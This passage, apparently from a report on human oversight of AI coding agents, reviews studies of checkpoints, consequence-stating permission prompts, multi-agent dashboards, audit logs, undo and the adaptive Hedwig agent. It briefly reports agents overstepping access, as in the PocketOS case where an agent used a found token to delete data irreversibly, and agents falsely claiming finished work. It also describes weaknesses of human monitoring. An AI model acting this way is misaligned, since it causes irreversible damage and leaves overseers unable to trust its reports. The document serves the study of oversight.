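| After every five actions | 28 minutes | 32 minutes |
| After every action | 60 minutes | 63 minutes |

Checking every five actions adds six minutes if nothing goes wrong and saves nine if the agent makes this mistake. It therefore saves time on average only if the chance of the mistake is above 40%.

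Zhou and colleagues then had 48 people supervise agents and repair their mistakes, both with the model's checkpoints and with a single check at the end. The checkpoints cut the average task time by 13.54%, and 39 of the 48 participants (81%) preferred them. The experiment didn't compare checkpoints with approving every action. One of the eight people in the earlier study said they would rather do a task themselves than check each step.

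The time saved probably depends a good deal on how often the agent fails. Zhou and colleagues cite tests in which agents often succeeded only 30% to 60% of the time. People have less reason to stop and check a more reliable agent, at least if the only aim is to save time.

Besides saving time, checkpoints can prevent damage, but one after action 10 is too late to stop an irreversible deletion in action 7. Developers seem to want check-ins that depend on what the agent is about to do. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% wanted one before changes to critical, live or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted one when their instructions were ambiguous.

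The same developers stepped in most often because the agent had misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction (65%). Only 34% stepped in because the agent was about to run a risky command. Wu and colleagues therefore suggest that agents confirm the goal and scope before they start. For "fix the failing test", the agent could ask a single question, whether it may change the test itself.

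### Prompts that state the consequences

Many permission prompts show a command without explaining what it will do. Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts also show whether people can undo the action and how, with stronger warnings when they can't. For the command that resets the test database, the prompt might read, "This erases every record in the test database. The last backup is from March."

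The experiment by Hossain and colleagues supports part of this, since volunteers approved far fewer unsafe requests when the prompt was organised around the consequence. It didn't separately test information about undo. Wu and colleagues leave open whether previews would improve developers' decisions or only make developers more confident.

A prompt can show an action's consequences only if the software can predict them. Yan built a classifier that uses a tool's name, description and inputs to predict whether the tool can, for example, delete something or spend money. On 100 new tools, some deliberately chosen to be difficult, it matched human reviewers on the main kind of action for 90% and on the complete set of actions for 69%. A prompt that wrongly describes a deletion as harmless could be worse than one that shows only the command, because it gives the developer a reason not to check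 the command.

The software also has to detect how the agent is carrying out an action, because that can affect whether the action can be undone. At PocketOS, a prompt reading "you can undo this for 48 hours" would have been correct for a deletion through Railway's dashboard but disastrously wrong for the request the agent sent.

Descriptions of consequences can also be used to set standing rules. In Yan's experiment, one group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. This group blocked the least overreach, 20.1 percentage points less than the group that approved actions one by one.

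The categories were clear enough, but people mostly used them to postpone the decision. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which only meant another prompt later, whereas "never" would have limited the agent. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, a person had approved 133 when asked. Classifier mistakes can't explain the result, because the researchers had checked every category by hand for this experiment.

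### A dashboard for several agents

A developer with three agents running in separate windows can easily miss one that has stopped to ask a question. Long, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ParallelPilot*, tested a tool designed for this problem. ParallelPilot works alongside existing coding agents and has three parts:

- A planning screen shows which tasks depend on each other or would change the same file, and suggests how to divide them among agents.
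- A logger keeps each session's full record, a shorter account of changes and decisions, and a brief summary.
- A dashboard shows a card for each task, with the files the agent has touched. The card is blue while the agent works, blinks yellow when it needs an answer, and turns green when it reports that it has finished. A button opens the agent's own terminal.

Sixteen developers worked on two projects of six tasks each, one with ParallelPilot and one with GitHub Copilot alone. They had 20 minutes for each project.

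| | Copilot alone | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, out of six | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tasks completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| "I noticed when agents finished or needed me" (1 to 7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Success in redirecting agents, self-rated (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |
| Feeling of control (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |

Developers completed tasks 63% faster and became much more aware of when an agent needed them. The differences in the last two rows could be due to chance, though with only 16 participants, the study could have missed a modest improvement. Developers rated their own interventions, so the study can't show whether those interventions worked better or worse. Nobody had to review or merge the code, which is when many mistakes would be found.

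The interviews suggest why control didn't clearly improve. Developers can see from a yellow card that an agent is stuck, but they can't tell from a blue card whether a busy agent is doing the right thing. Some of the tedious work the dashboard removed had been useful. Two participants said switching between sessions normally refreshed their memory of what each agent was doing, and another described using the tool as "giving up my internal representation". Long and colleagues recommend making it easy for developers to get from each summary to the code and decisions behind it.

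A dashboard like this might increase the agents' actual autonomy. The developers ran about one more agent at a time and got more done, but it's unclear whether they felt better able to correct the work. If they judged the agents' work no more often than before, each judgement covered more of it.

### When transparency stops helping

Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, tested whether people do better when they can see what automation is doing. They ran three experiments with licensed crews in full simulators of nuclear control rooms. In the first two, displays showed the activity of automation attached to individual parts of the plant, such as controllers and protection systems, which appeared to help the crews. In the third, automation took over whole procedures and dedicated displays showed what it was doing, but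 the benefits did not recur.

A coding agent that updates a login library is much more like the automation in the third experiment, while the controls around the agent are more like the automation in the first two. A light that shows whether the sandbox is on, or whether the classifier has just blocked a command, only has to show the state of a small device with a few possible states. A running account of the agent's progress covers a long series of choices and takes much more work to follow.

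The experiments therefore give better support for showing the state of an agent's controls than for narrating its work. ParallelPilot's results fit this, since simple status signals helped people notice things but didn't clearly help them steer. The particular displays in the third experiment did not repeat the earlier benefits. Better displays might, but Skraaning and Jamieson advise caution about extending the principle to automation that acts as an agent. A company that adds detail to its dashboard should check whether people catch more planted errors with it.

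Users may also leave the extra detail unread. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 42% of respondents said they sometimes skipped or cut back on reading an agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. Even users who read all the visible reasoning get an incomplete picture. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

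### Logs and undo

Many developers want a record of an agent's actions that they can consult later. Salerno and colleagues found that 58% of respondents wanted persistent information or audit logs, and one interviewee imagined a map of the file system that showed everywhere the agent had been. However, only 20% of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues said they logged or audited agents' actions.

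The program around the model should write the log, because the agent's own account can be wrong. In the same survey, 41% of respondents often saw agents claim to have finished when parts of the work were missing or broken. Mitchell and colleagues suggest comparing agents' summaries with the raw record of their actions, which would reveal some of these false claims. But the raw record can run to hundreds of lines, so Salerno and colleagues recommend making it easier to find important actions, unexpected behaviour and the resources an agent has used.

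A log can't stop an agent's actions by itself. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions overnight, and the developer sees in the log the next morning that action 140 deleted a settings file. If the tool can restore files, the developer can put it back. If action 140 instead emailed the wrong price list to 3,000 customers, the log is mainly useful for identifying who needs an apology.

Wu and colleagues recommend checkpoints and rollback for other actions as well as code changes, so that people don't have to catch every problem before approving an action. They leave the question of how much this would help to future studies. Developers asked for reversibility least often, which is a little surprising because undo is the only one of the three that can still help after everyone has missed a mistake. Perhaps many already feel protected by version control, which can restore saved code but not a database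 or an inbox.

The PocketOS deletion shows the difference between informing people and limiting the agent or the damage. Even an excellent dashboard would only have shown someone the deletion as it happened. A narrower token would have prevented it, and a delay would have made it reversible. Better information could still have helped if Crane, the founder, had known what the token could do before the agent found it.

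### Autonomy that adapts to the developer

Fixed limits suit some developers badly, and the same developer may want different limits for different files. Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026), in *Hedwig*, present a coding agent that learns when to ask from the developer's earlier decisions. Hedwig first checks firm rules, such as "never write to files under config/prod/", which the surrounding program enforces regardless of what the model proposes. For other actions, it calculates a score from 13 features, including the size of the change, earlier approvals and refusals, and how confident the model says it is. Each new decision by the developer adjusts the weight of these features. In the demonstration, the score led to one of three results:

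- **Above 0.90:** the action runs silently and appears only in the summary at the end.
- **From 0.20 to 0.90:** the action runs, and Hedwig flags it for inspection afterwards.
- **Below 0.20:** Hedwig stops and asks.

The developer can see the learned preferences and revoke one, such as the preference for changes to the project's public interface, without losing the rest. The final summary also separates questions triggered by Hedwig's rules from those that came from the model itself. These features show the agent's autonomy in more detail than the name of a mode does. But the agent's behaviour can change without any command from the developer, so an action that needed approval last week may run without a prompt today.

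Shukla and colleagues have tested Hedwig only with invented developers. After training on the decisions of a "cautious" developer, Hedwig had to make 11 changes to a small project. Another AI model judged that four of them required a question. Hedwig asked about all four, plus two others. Claude Code, with the same preferences written in its instruction file, asked about two of the four. For a "permissive" developer who needed no questions, Hedwig asked four and Claude Code asked none. Each test ran only once, and Hedwig had an advantage from its training examples.

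The more basic problem is that repeated approvals may come from fatigue or deadlines rather than a preference for fewer questions, as Salerno and colleagues point out. In the test, Hedwig inferred this preference if a developer had approved at least 90% of actions. Claude Code's users approve more than 90% of permission prompts, so many of them might meet that threshold, including those who never read the prompts. Hedwig also records how carefully a developer reviews changes, which could help, but nobody has tested whether Hedwig can distinguish satisfied developers from tired ones.

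Developers may also see what the system has learned without understanding it. In another demonstration with three invented developers, Hedwig learned to give more weight to the model's stated confidence in every case, with the largest shift for the permissive developer. After a run of approvals, a developer could therefore be less likely to catch an agent that is confidently wrong. Few developers would work that out from a list of numbers, so the display should probably include a written explanation.

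Hedwig doesn't yet account for whether a code change is reversible. Adding this would be a sensible next step, because wrongly guessing what the developer wants matters much less when the developer can undo the result.

### Friction, rotation and practice

Besides these changes to what the agent does or displays, Mitchell and colleagues want to change the reviewer's working conditions. Some measures deliberately add friction so that the reviewer thinks before clicking. A developer might have to write down the likely cause of a failing test before seeing the agent's diagnosis, or answer a question such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" Other measures would let the agent finish a unit of work before showing all the changes, so that the reviewer can judge related actions together.

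Employers could also watch for signs that reviews are becoming careless, such as reviews getting shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or taking no longer when the work becomes more complicated. If a reviewer misses a planted error, the employer could offer a break, a change of task or more training. Whether or not these signs appear, Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular breaks, rotation between tasks, and practice without AI. Scheduled breaks don't depend on reviewers noticing that they are tired.

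These measures have considerable drawbacks. Tracking how long people spend on each approval is workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, and an employer could use the data in performance reviews. Once reviewers know that quick approvals count against them, they can leave a prompt open for 30 seconds and then approve it unread. People may also dislike tools that make them think harder, which gives vendors a reason not to build them. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 63% of developers already found at least half of ten supervision activities very or extremely demanding, so extra friction would be easier to justify for irreversible actions than for every edit.

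Reviewers can rotate only if there is more than one of them, and about a third of the developers in that survey identified as freelancers or independent developers. Even in a large company, a fresh reviewer may be more alert but know much less about the code.

Mitchell and colleagues also recommend that the person who reviews an agent's work shouldn't benefit from its approval. This removes one reason to approve too quickly, but the developer who gave the agent its task is often the only person who knows what they meant. That developer could confirm that the agent did what they wanted, while a colleague judges whether the work is safe. This would take two people's time, so a team would probably reserve it for changes such as a new login system on a live website.
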